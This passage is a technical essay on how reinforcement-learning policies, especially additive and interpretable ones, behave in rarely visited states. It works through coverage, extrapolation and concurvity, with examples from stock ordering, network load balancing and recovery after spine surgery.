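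Counting the final policy's visits gives a much smaller region, as Lan, Zhang and Hsieh demonstrated in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023). They trained agents separately on the same simulated robots, then had each one take over in the middle of another's successful run. Humanoid agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, failed 3.9% of the time when they continued from their own states and 81.6% of the time when they continued from other PPO agents' states. Each agent had learned its own posture and usually could not recover from another's. With a four-legged robot, which falls less easily, the failure rate from other agents' states was about 4%. So a state that is routine for one good policy can be new to another, and this matters more in tasks where recovery is harder.

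To judge whether training shaped an action in a state, an overseer needs a list of the visits to that state during training, with their dates. To judge how often the action will matter, the overseer needs a list of visits during deployment, or a forecast of them if the policy hasn't launched yet.

### Visits that come in runs

A thousand visits to a state may provide much less information than a thousand independent observations. For example, sixty evenings with more than 50 units on the shelf could come from sixty separate gluts or from one sixty-day episode in which hardly anyone came to the shop. The visit count is the same in both cases, so a useful record also includes the number of episodes.

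Each action affects the next state, so visits depend on each other and small errors can carry a policy away from its data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse a policy that copies an expert, as a distilled tree copies a neural network. Suppose the copy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Over *T* steps, it can make up to T²ε mistakes, because one mistake may lead to states that the expert's demonstrations don't cover. For a sixty-day episode and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 3.6 mistakes, compared with 0.06 if mistakes had no effect on later states. A copy that can recover within a few steps makes far fewer mistakes than this upper limit.

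Continuous actions can make the drift worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that for some systems the error of a smooth, deterministic policy trained by imitation grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though disturbances to the system itself die out. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations avoid this.

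DAgger, the remedy Ross and colleagues proposed, runs the copy, has the expert give the right action for each state the copy reaches, adds those answers to the data and trains the copy again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method. An overseer should check whether the data cover the states the copy visits, since data that cover the expert's states well may not cover the copy's.

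### Actions that nobody tried

Even after thousands of visits to a state, we can know little about what to do there. If the shop's policy orders 20 every time it has 20 on the shelf and 20 on the way, the record shows how that order turned out but not whether 25 would have been better. *A Tutorial* (2025), on learning from a fixed set of recorded experience, therefore states the natural requirement that the data should include every state-action pair that some policy could reach.

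*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expresses coverage as the frequency of a state-action pair under a given policy divided by its frequency in the data. *Full coverage* means that this ratio has a finite upper limit across all policies and pairs. *Partial coverage* requires this only for the best policy. Either condition can hold even when the data contain very few examples of a pair that the best policy uses. If the best policy would use a pair once in 100 steps and the data contain it once in 100,000, the ratio is 1,000, which is finite, but a record of 100,000 steps holds only about one example.

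Counting distinct pairs also doesn't measure how much data lies near a particular state. In a study of factory scheduling, *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found that the dataset with the densest data around the states a good policy uses had only about half as many distinct pairs as a dataset of random schedules. An overseer asking about one state needs to know the density of data around that state.

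*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short program that scores a proposed action by its average distance to the nearest recorded actions, but for real systems it advises measuring coverage conditioned on the state. Once the shop's policy has settled, orders of 26 are common in the record, but only on evenings when the stock and the incoming delivery add up to 34. Because the program compares only actions, it would score an order of 26 as familiar even on an evening with 90 units on the shelf.

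## How additive models behave beyond their data

Where an additive policy had no training data, its output depends on the type of curve the developer chose and on the developer's decision to add the curves up. Developers often make both choices without rare states in mind. The type of curve matters most when a single feature leaves its usual range, and adding the curves up matters most when familiar values occur in a new combination.

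### Past the last data point

Suppose a developer fits several types of curve to the same record of evenings in the shop. On those evenings, the right contribution from stock is 20 minus the number of units on the shelf. The record has thousands of evenings at each stock level up to 30, two at each level from 31 to 35, and none above 35. The curves are almost identical up to 30 units, but they differ greatly at 90.

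An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) builds each curve from many small decision trees that test only one feature, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree adds one constant below its cut-off and another above it, so the curve is a series of steps. A tree needs data on both sides of a cut-off, so the curve has no steps beyond the last data point and stays flat. At any stock level above 35, f(x) = f(35) = −15.

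A neural shape function with one hidden layer has the form

f(x) = b + v₁ max(0, w₁x + c₁) + v₂ max(0, w₂x + c₂) + …

Each term after b is a *ReLU* unit, which is flat on one side of a kink and sloped on the other. To the right of the last kink, the curve is a straight line whose slope is the sum of v × w over the units with positive w. An *ELU* unit replaces the zero part with e^z − 1, where z is the unit's input, which levels off at −1 as z becomes more negative. With ELU units, the curve approaches a straight line, and its distance from that line shrinks exponentially.

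Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, tested how soon the predictions of trained ReLU networks become straight lines outside the data. They fitted straight lines to these predictions along directions leading away from the origin, and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that an idealised, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer recovers a straight-line target everywhere if it has enough data covering all directions from the origin. With one input, this only requires an unbroken range of data on both sides of zero, which the shop could get by subtracting the average stock from each reading. In the paper's experiments, networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

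A real network may become straight but have the wrong slope. The function

f(x) = 20 − x + v max(0, x − 35)

fits every recorded evening perfectly for any value of v, because the last unit is zero on all of them. For the same reason, the data never push v in either direction, so it can keep its random starting value. If v is 0, the contribution at 90 units is −70. If v is 1, it is −15, and if v is about 1.055, it is −12, the value on the manager's plot. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, show a similar failure in a network trained on a cubic function between −2 and 2, which fitted almost perfectly in that range and behaved arbitrarily outside it. They suggest that disagreement between networks with different starting weights could serve as a measure of uncertainty, and developers can draw such disagreement as a band around a shape function.

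A *cubic spline* joins pieces of cubic polynomials at points called knots. Past the last knot, some programs simply continue the last piece, and then a tiny error in its cubic term grows with the cube of the distance. Suppose the last piece starts at 30 units:

f(x) = −10 − (x − 30) + 0.001 (x − 30)³

At 35 units, it is wrong by an eighth of a unit. At 90 units, the cubic term adds 216, which brings the contribution to +146. Other programs apply a boundary rule, such as extending the curve as a straight line with the slope it has at the edge of the data, which gives about −66.

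Penalties on complicated curves have the most effect where data are scarce. A *fused lasso additive model* (FLAM) fits a level for each observed value of a feature and adds a penalty of λ for each unit of difference between neighbouring levels. If the model minimises half the sum of squared errors plus this penalty, and the last n evenings are merged into one level, the penalty moves that level λ/n from their average towards the neighbouring level. A step smaller than λ/n disappears. The ten evenings above 30 units average −13, next to a well-supported level of −10. With λ at 20, the penalty moves their level by 20/10, or 2 units, to −11. If 2,000 evenings supported the step, it would shrink by only 0.01. Spline programs usually penalise curvature, which makes a sparse stretch straighter but not necessarily flatter.

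| Type of curve | Contribution at 90 units | Order, with 20 units on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted steps | −15 | 5 |
| ReLU network continuing with the slope at the edge | −70 | 0 |
| Cubic spline, last piece continued | +146 | 166 |
| Cubic spline, straight boundary rule | −66 | 0 |
| Steps with a fused penalty | −11 | 9 |

The straight lines give the best order here because the right rule happens to be a straight line until the order reaches zero. If the supplier required at least 5 units a day, the boosted steps would be right.

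Shen and Meinshausen point out that flat extrapolation can be desirable, because the predictions of a tree ensemble stay within the range of outcomes in the data. A forest that averages whole trees does stay within that range, but a sum of separate curves can leave it. The shop's orders normally run from 13 to 27, but its additive policy would order 41 on an evening with 6 units on the shelf and 13 on the way, both familiar values.

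Inside a gap, the curve has data on both sides, which limits how far it can stray. Suppose the record also has evenings with 75 units on the shelf, where the right contribution is −55. An EBM stays at −15 for part of the gap and then drops to −55. Software often puts the drop halfway, but a drop anywhere in the gap would fit the data equally well. Networks and splines usually cross more gradually. If the slope of a cubic piece is off by 0.1 at one edge of this gap, its error in the middle is half a unit. The same slope error in a straight line from 35 to 90 causes an error of 5.5 units at 90.

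### When two features move together

Even within the usual ranges, the data may not determine the curves. Some of this ambiguity has no effect on the policy's actions. For example, a program could add 5 to the stock curve and subtract 5 from the curve for yesterday's order without changing the order in any state. Developers usually prevent such shifts by making each curve average zero over the data. A similar problem arises in models with interaction terms, which depend on two features. Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* that an effect could move between a feature's own curve and its interaction terms without changing any prediction. EBM software includes a step called purification to rule this out.

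Closely related features cause a more serious problem. Suppose two features are equal in every visited state. The rules 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then fit the data equally well. In a state where x₁ is 9 and x₂ is 1, they give 18, 2 and 10. The rule a·x₁ + (2 − a)·x₂ fits just as well for any number a and gives 2 + 8a in the new state, so the data are compatible with any output there.

The general name for this problem is *concurvity*. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, a separate paper from the inventory study, define it as the existence of a constant c₀ and functions g₁, g₂ and so on, not all zero, such that

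c₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … = 0

at every data point. Anyone can add these functions to a fitted model and get different curves with the same outputs on the data. With two equal features, x₁ − x₂ = 0 is an example. Concurvity can also occur without ordinary correlation. If x₁ follows a bell curve centred on zero and x₂ is its absolute value, their correlation is zero, although |x₁| − x₂ = 0 everywhere. This can't happen when two features are jointly Gaussian. As Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Extreme Eigenvalues of Nonlinear Correlation Matrices with Applications to Additive Models*, note, the strongest correlation between any functions of the two then has the same size as their ordinary correlation.

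*Regularisation* adds a term to the training objective that favours some models over others, so it can choose between rules that fit equally well. A penalty on squared coefficients favours x₁ + x₂, because 1² + 1² is smaller than 2² + 0², and the output at (9, 1) is then 10. A penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients is 2 for all three rules, so it has no preference. Siems and colleagues instead penalise the average absolute correlation between the contributions of each pair of features:

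R = average of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))| over all pairs

With two equal features, this penalty favours using only one, so the output at (9, 1) is 18 or 2. In their experiments with equal features, neural additive models used both features without the penalty. With it, they used only one, which depended on their random starting weights. When the correlation was 0.9 and only the first feature affected the outcome, the penalised models were more likely to use the first, so the roughly 19% of each feature's variance not shared with the other evidently helped to distinguish them.

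Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, object that a stable choice may still be arbitrary. They simulated an outcome that depended directly on three features, then replaced one of them with a feature that had partly caused it. The neural additive models' average error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 between runs. They recommend showing experts several well-fitting models instead of one. For the two equal features, an overseer would see 18, 2 and 10 side by side and could tell that training had not determined the value.

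### What adding up the curves makes possible

When features vary more independently, an additive model can predict the policy's output for combinations that aren't in its data. Suppose the shop's policy orders 35 units when there are 10 on the shelf and 15 on the way. It orders 25 when there are 10 on the shelf and 25 on the way, and 15 when there are 30 on the shelf and 15 on the way. If the policy is additive, it must order 15 + 25 − 35 = 5 when there are 30 on the shelf and 25 on the way.

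Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove when this kind of inference works. They consider a training distribution P and a new distribution Q, and ask whether two models that agree on P must also agree on Q. Their measure is the largest possible value, over all pairs of additive models f and g, of the ratio

τ = E_Q[(f − g)²] / E_P[(f − g)²]

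where E_Q and E_P are averages over the two distributions. For two features with a finite number of values, they prove that

τ ≤ (2 / λ₂) × max Q(xᵢ = t) / P(xᵢ = t)

where the maximum is over both features and all their values. This bound is finite under two conditions:

1. Every individual feature value that occurs under Q also occurs under P.
2. The combinations that occur under P form a connected network. To check this, draw a dot for each value of each feature and a line between two dots whenever those values occur together. There must be a path between any two dots.

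λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix describing this network. It is zero if the network is split into separate pieces, and small if only a few lines connect its parts.

In the earlier example of two features with ten bins each and visits only on the diagonal, the network has ten separate pieces, so there is no guarantee. Visits to nine more combinations, just beside the diagonal, would connect it. An additive model's outputs on the 19 visited combinations would then determine its outputs on the other 81. Calculating the output at a far corner uses all 19, alternately added and subtracted, so an error in any of them affects the result. For a Q spread evenly over all 100 combinations, the bound is about 280 if the training visits are spread evenly over the 19, compared with 2 if they are spread evenly over all 100.

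*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) identifies which new combinations can be worked out this way. It encodes each combination as a list of ones and zeros marking the value of each feature. The data determine an additive function's output at a new combination if that combination's encoding is a weighted sum of encodings in the data, with weights that add up to 1. In the example with 30 on the shelf and 25 on the way, the weights are 1, 1 and −1.

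For continuous features, Dong and Ma assume that each feature has the same distribution under P and Q and that every pair of features is jointly Gaussian. With d features, they prove that

τ ≤ d / λ_min

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix under P and must be above zero. With two features, it is simply 1 minus the absolute correlation. If the shop's daily sales are independent and Gaussian, its policy produces a correlation of −0.71 between stock and yesterday's order, so τ is at most 2/0.29, or about 6.8. Two additive policies whose orders differ by a root-mean-square average of 1 unit on visited evenings can therefore differ by at most 2.6 units, on the same kind of average, over any new mix of evenings that keeps the two individual distributions. With a correlation of 0.99, τ could be as high as 200, and if the two features always move together exactly,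 there is no bound.

This limits how much two additive policies can differ if they agree on all visited evenings. They can't differ much, on average, over new combinations of familiar values. With 90 units on the shelf, however, one can still order 8 and the other 0, because 90 is itself an unfamiliar value. The agreement has to be in the sums, before any rounding or cap, and the difference in a single state may be larger than the average. Unrestricted networks offer no such guarantee, since Dong and Ma also prove that two-layer networks can agree perfectly on P and behave very differently on Q. Dong and Ma call their assumptions "stylized", and few real features are exactly Gaussian.

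### When the right rule has interactions

Two additive models can agree and both be wrong. For their outputs to be right, the right rule must also be additive, or nearly so. Dong and Ma state this condition in terms of ε, the mean squared difference between the right rule and some additive model, averaged over an equal mix of P and Q. Any additive model then satisfies

error on Q ≤ (8τ + 4) ε + 4τ × error on P

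where both errors are mean squares. Interactions leave the coverage conditions intact, because those depend only on the data. What fails is the assumption that ε is zero. In the shop, with τ at 6.8, the bound multiplies ε by about 58.

The training error may not reveal the problem. Suppose the shop wants to predict how many delivered units will not fit on its shelf, which has room for 100. Everything fits with 20 units on the shelf and 10 on the way, with 80 and 10, and with 20 and 50. An additive model that is perfect in those three cases must predict 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 for 80 on the shelf and 50 on the way, but 30 units will not fit. The overflow occurs only when both numbers are high, and none of the three cases has that combination.

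Interactions can also make a curve misleading where data are plentiful. In *Neural Additive Experts*, Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026) simulated 10,000 cases in which one feature had a wavy effect that turned upside down when a second feature switched between −1 and 1. The neural additive model averaged the two waves into a nearly straight line, which was wrong for both values of the second feature. In their tests on real data, the importance of interactions varied. A neural additive model had an error of 0.572 on housing prices, compared with 0.443 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree program that allows interactions, but the two were equally accurate on a credit dataset.

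Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, try to learn interactions from data in which only one feature at a time departs from its baseline, as when researchers test drugs singly and want to predict their effects together. Their method, DExtrI, uses the model

Y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + g₁(β₁·x + h₁(ε)) + g₂(β₂·x + h₂(ε)) + …

Each β·x is a weighted sum of features, and ε is random noise. The noise enters before the nonlinear function g, an idea from Shen and Meinshausen. Because the noise changes the input to g, the spread of outcomes at one dose carries information about how g behaves at other inputs.

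Suppose each of two drugs alone doubles a typical measurement from 1 to 2. Together, they should give 3 if their effects add and 4 if they multiply. The typical single-drug measurements fit both possibilities, but their spread may distinguish them. The spread doubles along with the measurement if noise enters before an exponential function, but stays the same if noise enters afterwards. Under its assumptions, DExtrI can use this difference to infer how the drugs combine.

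Šola and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that single-feature data can determine the outcomes for all combinations within the observed ranges. The interaction part must always increase with the noise. Each g must be made of exponentials and polynomials, and cannot be just a polynomial. The noise functions must be unbounded and grow at different rates, and no two interactions may involve the same set of features. Their software does not enforce all of these conditions.

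The results were mixed. In one drug study, the models were trained on 11,856 single-drug measurements and tested on 358,560 measurements of combinations. The mean squared error was 1.05 for DExtrI and 1.68 for a neural additive model, on a scale where 1 is the variance of the training outcomes, so even the better model was often far off. In a second, larger drug study, the neural additive model did better, with an error of 0.73 against 0.82. On power-plant data, where the training cases lay near the axes but not exactly on them, the neural additive model's error fell from 70 to 4.4 as the share of data used for training rose from 10% to 25%. An ordinary network's error fell from 21 to 4.9, so the additive model did much worse when coverage was narrowest. A developer copying a deterministic policy could not use DExtrI's main idea, because the policy's outputs contain no noise.

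### Equally accurate models with different curves

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) tested how much the fitting method affects the curves of generalized additive models (GAMs). They compared nine methods: two versions of EBM, two of XGBoost limited to single-split trees, cubic splines, FLAM and three forms of logistic regression. The ten datasets ranged from 457 heart patients to 284,807 records for detecting credit fraud. The others covered income, breast cancer, cancelled subscriptions, reoffending, and deaths in hospital or from pneumonia.

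The accuracy measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The average AUC over the ten datasets was 86.6% for both EBM and XGBoost, 86.5% for splines and 86.4% for FLAM. The comparison did not include neural additive models, but Xiong and colleagues later found them about as accurate as splines and EBMs on most of their own datasets.

The curves could still differ between models. On COMPAS, a dataset of defendants in Broward County, Florida, one version of EBM showed almost no effect of race on reoffending, while a spline model showed a strong one. The spline's curve for length of stay rose steeply, while the curve from a third model, FLAM, was flat. All three models had AUCs between 74.2% and 74.5%.

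The version of EBM that showed almost no effect of race builds each new tree on whichever feature reduces the error most, so it relies on fewer features. The standard EBM builds trees on each feature in turn. Chang and colleagues compared the two by racial group, using cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to what happened. The Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

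| Dataset and group (labels from the datasets) | People | Standard EBM | Best-feature EBM | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, all | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.5% |
| COMPAS, White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.0% |
| COMPAS, Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | +1.5% |
| COMPAS, Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.5% |
| COMPAS, Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% |
| Adult, all | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.3% |
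| Adult, White | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.2% |
| Adult, Indian/Eskimo | 311 | 0.204 | 0.219 | +7.1% |
| Adult, Other | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.1% |

The results for the two smallest groups, with 31 and 11 people, changed in opposite directions, and either change could easily be due to chance. The Adult figures are somewhat more reliable. A feature that matters only to a small group does little to reduce the total loss, so a program that picks the biggest improvement at each step tends to leave it out. For the same reason, an additive policy trained to use few features could leave out one that matters only in rare states.

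Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based additive models, partly because steps can show sudden changes that smooth curves hide. In intensive care records, hospitals had often not measured healthier patients' oxygen levels, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. EBM and FLAM showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332, while the spline smoothed it away and distorted the curve on both sides. Chang and colleagues also observe that splines extrapolate over-confidently where data are sparse. When they ranked five methods on six criteria, including accuracy and the detection of such anomalies, EBM and XGBoost ranked highest overall.

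Tree-based models didn't perform best on every criterion. When the researchers generated outcomes from known curves, FLAM and XGBoost had the best worst-case scores for recovering those curves, and EBM did only slightly better than splines. Tree-based models also produced jumps in blood-pressure curves when the true curve was smooth. The remark about over-confident splines is based on looking at plots, and the researchers didn't test it with cases outside the data.

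The rows in all ten datasets describe people or events. None of the datasets came from a policy, and the fitted models did not influence which rows were included. But a policy can create concurvity in its own data, as the shop's ordering rule does by tying stock to yesterday's order.

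## Additive controllers for stock ordering and surgical recovery

In their inventory study, Siems and colleagues trained an additive policy on data shaped by its own orders. Their simulated supply chain resembles the invented shop with two suppliers behind it, the second of which draws on an unlimited source. Customers buy about 20 units a day. When a stage runs short, it adds the unfilled order to a backlog and fills it later at a reduced price.

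The policy's 33 inputs are the stock at each of the three stages and the orders each stage placed on each of the last ten days. It sets three orders a day, so there are 99 curves, one for each pair of input and order. Siems and colleagues trained it with PPO, which limits how far a single update can change a policy. The critic that guided training was an ordinary network, but it plays no part in choosing orders. The curves use ELU units, so they become nearly straight outside the range of the training data.

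For comparison, the researchers also trained an ordinary network as the policy, tuning both kinds by random search. They then trained each kind from 20 random starts and ran every policy 50 times for 60 days. The score is the average total reward over the middle half of each kind's 1,000 runs. The additive policy scored 792.69 (confidence interval 779.96 to 804.90), and the ordinary network scored 730.27 (709.12 to 750.38). Using a readable policy therefore did not reduce the reward, at least in this one small chain over 60 days.

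### What the order-history curves show

Siems and colleagues chose which of the 99 curves to examine by averaging the absolute size of each input's contribution over a set of states. The retailer's order depended most on its own stock and its supplier's. The last stage's order depended most on past orders and hardly at all on current stock, which makes sense if past orders indicate how much is still in transit.

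A ranking of curves by average contribution depends on which states are averaged. If the states come from normal operation, a curve that adds 50 units to the order in one state in 10,000, and nothing elsewhere, has an average contribution of 0.005 units. It would rank near the bottom, and an overseer who read only the top few curves would miss it.

The published plots show the retailer's three most important order-history inputs in one trained policy. A larger order yesterday raises today's order, up to a point where the effect levels off. A larger order seven days earlier lowers it. Siems and colleagues hypothesize that a large recent order may be a sign of unfilled demand, and suggest that the response to older orders keeps the retailer from overstocking. Both explanations are guesses. Rewards rose and fell in a regular cycle as stocks emptied and refilled, but even with every curve, they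 found it difficult to say whether the policy was following stock thresholds, a schedule or some other rule.

The shading on the plots marks how often each value occurred. It shows that the retailer mostly ordered between 0 and 15 units and occasionally up to 60, so the part of the curve for large orders is based on much less data. If the levelling-off happens there, it may result as much from the form of the curve as from training.

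But the shading covers one input at a time, so it doesn't show which combinations of inputs occurred. Suppose one retailer orders 60 units every sixth day and nothing in between, while another orders 60 units a day for ten days and then nothing for fifty. Each places ten orders of 60 in sixty days, so the shading for yesterday's order is the same for both, apart from small differences at the start and end of the period. The shading for the order two days ago is also almost the same, because it records the same orders one day later, although only the second retailer was ever in a state where the last two orders were both 60.

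The developer could also shade a plot for every pair of inputs, but 33 inputs make 528 pairs and 5,456 triples. Splitting each input into "low" and "high" gives about 8.6 billion combinations, while the 1,000 test runs contained only 60,000 daily states. Most combinations will always be empty, but Dong and Ma's bound implies that an additive policy's output may still be well determined there.

### Longer runs and sudden demand

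Siems and colleagues also ran the trained policies for periods of 30 to 420 days. The additive policy scored higher than the ordinary network at 60 days but eventually lost money, while the ordinary network stayed profitable throughout. They suggest that a stable policy may need interactions between inputs, but call this speculative.

It may well be right, but additivity alone doesn't make a policy unstable. The invented shop's rule, which is to order 60 units minus the current stock and yesterday's order, is additive and keeps stock in bounds however long it runs. A stable rule for three stages with backlogs and longer delivery times could be more complicated.

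Small errors may also build up. A stage that orders half a unit a day more than it passes on has 30 extra units after 60 days and 210 after 420, so the longer run could reach stock levels that training never produced. The backlog could also grow, and it is not among the 33 inputs. A retailer with an empty shelf and no backlog would place the same order as one that owes customers 300 units, if their stocks and order histories matched. Comparing the states after day 60 with those in training would help to test whether stock levels moved outside the training range. Testing the effect of the backlog would also require a record of it.

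In another test, demand jumped halfway through a 60-day run, and the extra demand then shrank by a fifth each day. A jump of strength 1 doubled average demand on the first day. A jump of strength 4 raised it from 20 units to 100, and the extra demand added up to about 400 units, or twenty days of normal demand. Siems and colleagues also retrained both kinds of policy with a jump of strength 1 on day 30, using five random starts.

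| Strength of the jump | Additive | Ordinary network | Additive, retrained | Ordinary network, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 792.69 | 730.27 | 320.81 | 605.72 |
| 0.5 | 804.21 | 718.28 | 237.04 | 556.71 |
| 1 | 727.32 | 629.68 | 117.03 | 451.96 |
| 2 | 490.14 | 388.06 | −139.57 | 203.02 |
| 4 | −26.96 | −126.09 | −661.41 | −320.04 |

The original policies declined by similar amounts, 820 points for the additive policy and 856 for the ordinary network. The additive policy's small gain at strength 0.5 is within the margin of error.

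Surprisingly, retraining with sudden jumps in demand lowered the additive policy's score at strength 1, the jump it had trained on, from 727 to 117. After retraining, both kinds of policy also did worse when there was no jump, so they hadn't simply given up everyday profit for resilience. Siems and colleagues call the results preliminary and say they need more detailed investigation. That investigation could check whether training settings that work with steady demand also suit training with jumps. An overseer can't assume that a policy acts well in unusual states just because its training included them.

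### Newer additive policies

Several more recent additive policies use Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn a curve for every connection instead of a single weight. A KAN is additive only when it has one layer, because each further layer applies curves to the sums from the layer before. *Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) mentions uses of KANs, not all necessarily additive, in robotics, continuous control and load balancing. Developers can also obtain an additive policy by distillation, as *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) does for a wind farm.

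Singh, Marouani and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trained a one-layer KAN to divide traffic between a private link and the public internet. Over 100 simulated episodes, it did about as well as an ordinary network, with average rewards of −6.27 and −6.28 when the goal was throughput. They then replaced its curves with simple formulas:

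a = 1.3 − D/5 − (0.9C + 1)²/3 − 2N/5 + 3(10T + 0.6)²/32 − 30L/32

The action *a* runs from −1, which favours the internet link, to 1, which favours the private one. D is total demand and C is its recent change. For the internet link, N is the demand, T is the delay in seconds and L is the share of packets lost.

The last term looks wrong because it sends more traffic to the internet link when that link is losing packets. Singh and colleagues point out that loss in their simulations only ranged from 0 to about 0.15, so the term's effect is negligible compared with demand's. At a loss of 0.15, it moves the action by −0.14.

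That defence holds only within the training range. If a damaged cable caused the internet link to lose half its packets, the term would shift the action by −0.47, nearly a quarter of its range, towards the damaged link. The delay on that link would have to rise from zero to about 0.17 seconds to cancel that shift. Singh and colleagues suggest a sensible reason for the same oddity in another formula: after packets are lost, many senders slow down, which leaves room for new traffic. That could be true of ordinary congestion, but a damaged cable leaves no such room. An engineer can at least use the formula to calculate the effect before it happens.

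Ordering policies that can't be read directly also have trouble in rarely visited states. *Iterative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plotted the orders of trained networks over 100,000 simulated periods. The orders fell to zero as stock rose, much like those of a standard ordering rule. But most of the policies were less consistent at very low and very high stock levels, according to the paper because those states were rare in the simulations.

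Designers can reduce the problem by fixing part of a policy's form in advance. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) build known properties of optimal ordering rules into the network and find that this can make it more robust on data it was not trained on. *DeepStock* (2026) describes a method that builds in the idea of a base stock. By October 2025, Alibaba was using this method to reorder every product on its consumer platform.

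For the invented shop, a designer could require that every order equal a target minus both the stock and yesterday's order, or zero if the result is negative. With a target of 60, the shop would correctly order nothing at 90 units. The designer would use knowledge of stock to set the slope at full shelves, so training would not have to determine it. But if a network sets the target from other features, such as the season, the target could still be wrong in an unusual season.

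### Recommending steps after spine surgery

The policies so far turn a sum of curves directly into an action. Other methods use the sum to estimate the return of each action, and the policy then picks the action with the highest estimate. *NA²Q* (Liu, Zhu and Chen, 2023) applies the curves to the estimates of several cooperating agents. A reader can see how much each agent adds to the team's total, but each agent's own estimate still comes from an ordinary network.

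Emedom-Nnamdi, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Additive Value Functions*, stay closer to the state features. Their model singles out one feature *x*, such as the number of days since surgery, and has a separate set of functions for each action *a*:

Q(s, a) = g_a(x) + f_{1,a}(s₁, x) + f_{2,a}(s₂, x) + …

The function g_a is a curve, and each f is a surface over *x* and one other feature. With two actions, a reader can subtract one action's functions from the other's to see which features favour which action. A high curve for one action means little without the other action's curve for comparison.

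They applied the model to 67 patients recovering from spine surgery. A phone app recorded the patients' movements and asked them each day to rate their pain from 0 to 10. The state had nine features, including age, days since surgery, distance travelled and time spent at home. In one version, the action was whether the patient walked more or less than their median before surgery. In the other, it was the number of steps. The reward was the negative of the pain score.

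After removing days with missing entries, the researchers had 1,409 daily transitions from the first 60 days after surgery, about 21 per patient. They set the discount factor at 0.5, which puts about 94% of the weight on the first four days. The advice is therefore about pain in the next few days rather than recovery over months.

The model favoured walking more than before surgery, whichever feature Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues singled out. The advantage was largest in the first days after the operation, which agrees with the clinical practice of getting patients moving early. But patients in less pain may also find it easier to walk, and curves fitted to these records cannot easily separate that effect from a benefit of walking. The researchers describe their findings as associations and caution against treating them as significant without a fuller account of their uncertainty.

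The curve for travel distance was flat up to 150 km a day and then rose, as if very long journeys relieved pain. Most recorded days were well below that distance, with a median of 32 km and three quarters under about 62 km. The researchers suspect survivorship bias, because a few patients reported minimal pain during periods of heavy travel. Someone in severe pain is unlikely to travel 200 km, so the record contains hardly any bad days at that distance.

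In simulations, their estimates tended towards zero where data were sparse, partly because of a penalty that shrinks the functions. Zero is the best possible value here because pain scores make every reward zero or negative. With this discount factor, the true value of any action lies between −20 and 0. If all the functions for a rarely tried action shrank to zero, its estimated value would equal that of a patient who never feels pain, and the policy would choose it. This follows from the arithmetic; they did not observe it in the patients. Subtracting the average reward before fitting would make zero mean "average" instead.

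### Why rarely tried actions look good

Picking the highest estimate causes trouble even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose a program must choose one of three daily step targets for patients in a particular state, using a fixed set of records:

| Step target | Times tried | True value | Estimate if the few trials went well | Estimate if they went badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
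| Medium | 300 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| High | 2 | −9 | −6 | −12 |

If the two cases are equally likely, the estimate for the high target averages −9, which is correct. But the program picks the high target only when the trials went well, and the estimate is then −6 instead of −9. When they went badly, it picks the low target, whose estimate of −8 is correct. Its choices therefore have an average estimated value of −7 but an average true value of −8.5, which is worse than the −8 from always choosing the low target. This happens because the program is more likely to choose a target when errors make it look better than it is.

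The error then spreads to earlier states. Many training methods update the value of an action using the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Suppose a patient reports a pain score of 4 today and will be in the state above tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.5, today's estimate becomes −4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −7 if the trials went well. The true value under the chosen policy is −4 + 0.5 × (−9) = −8.5. Today's estimate is wrong because of two lucky days, even if today's state was visited thousands of times.

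*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) calls this kind of mistake *extrapolation error* and explains why fixed data make it worse. An agent that can still act in the environment will try the overrated action, get a worse result than it predicted and lower its estimate, but a program that learns only from old records never gets that correction.

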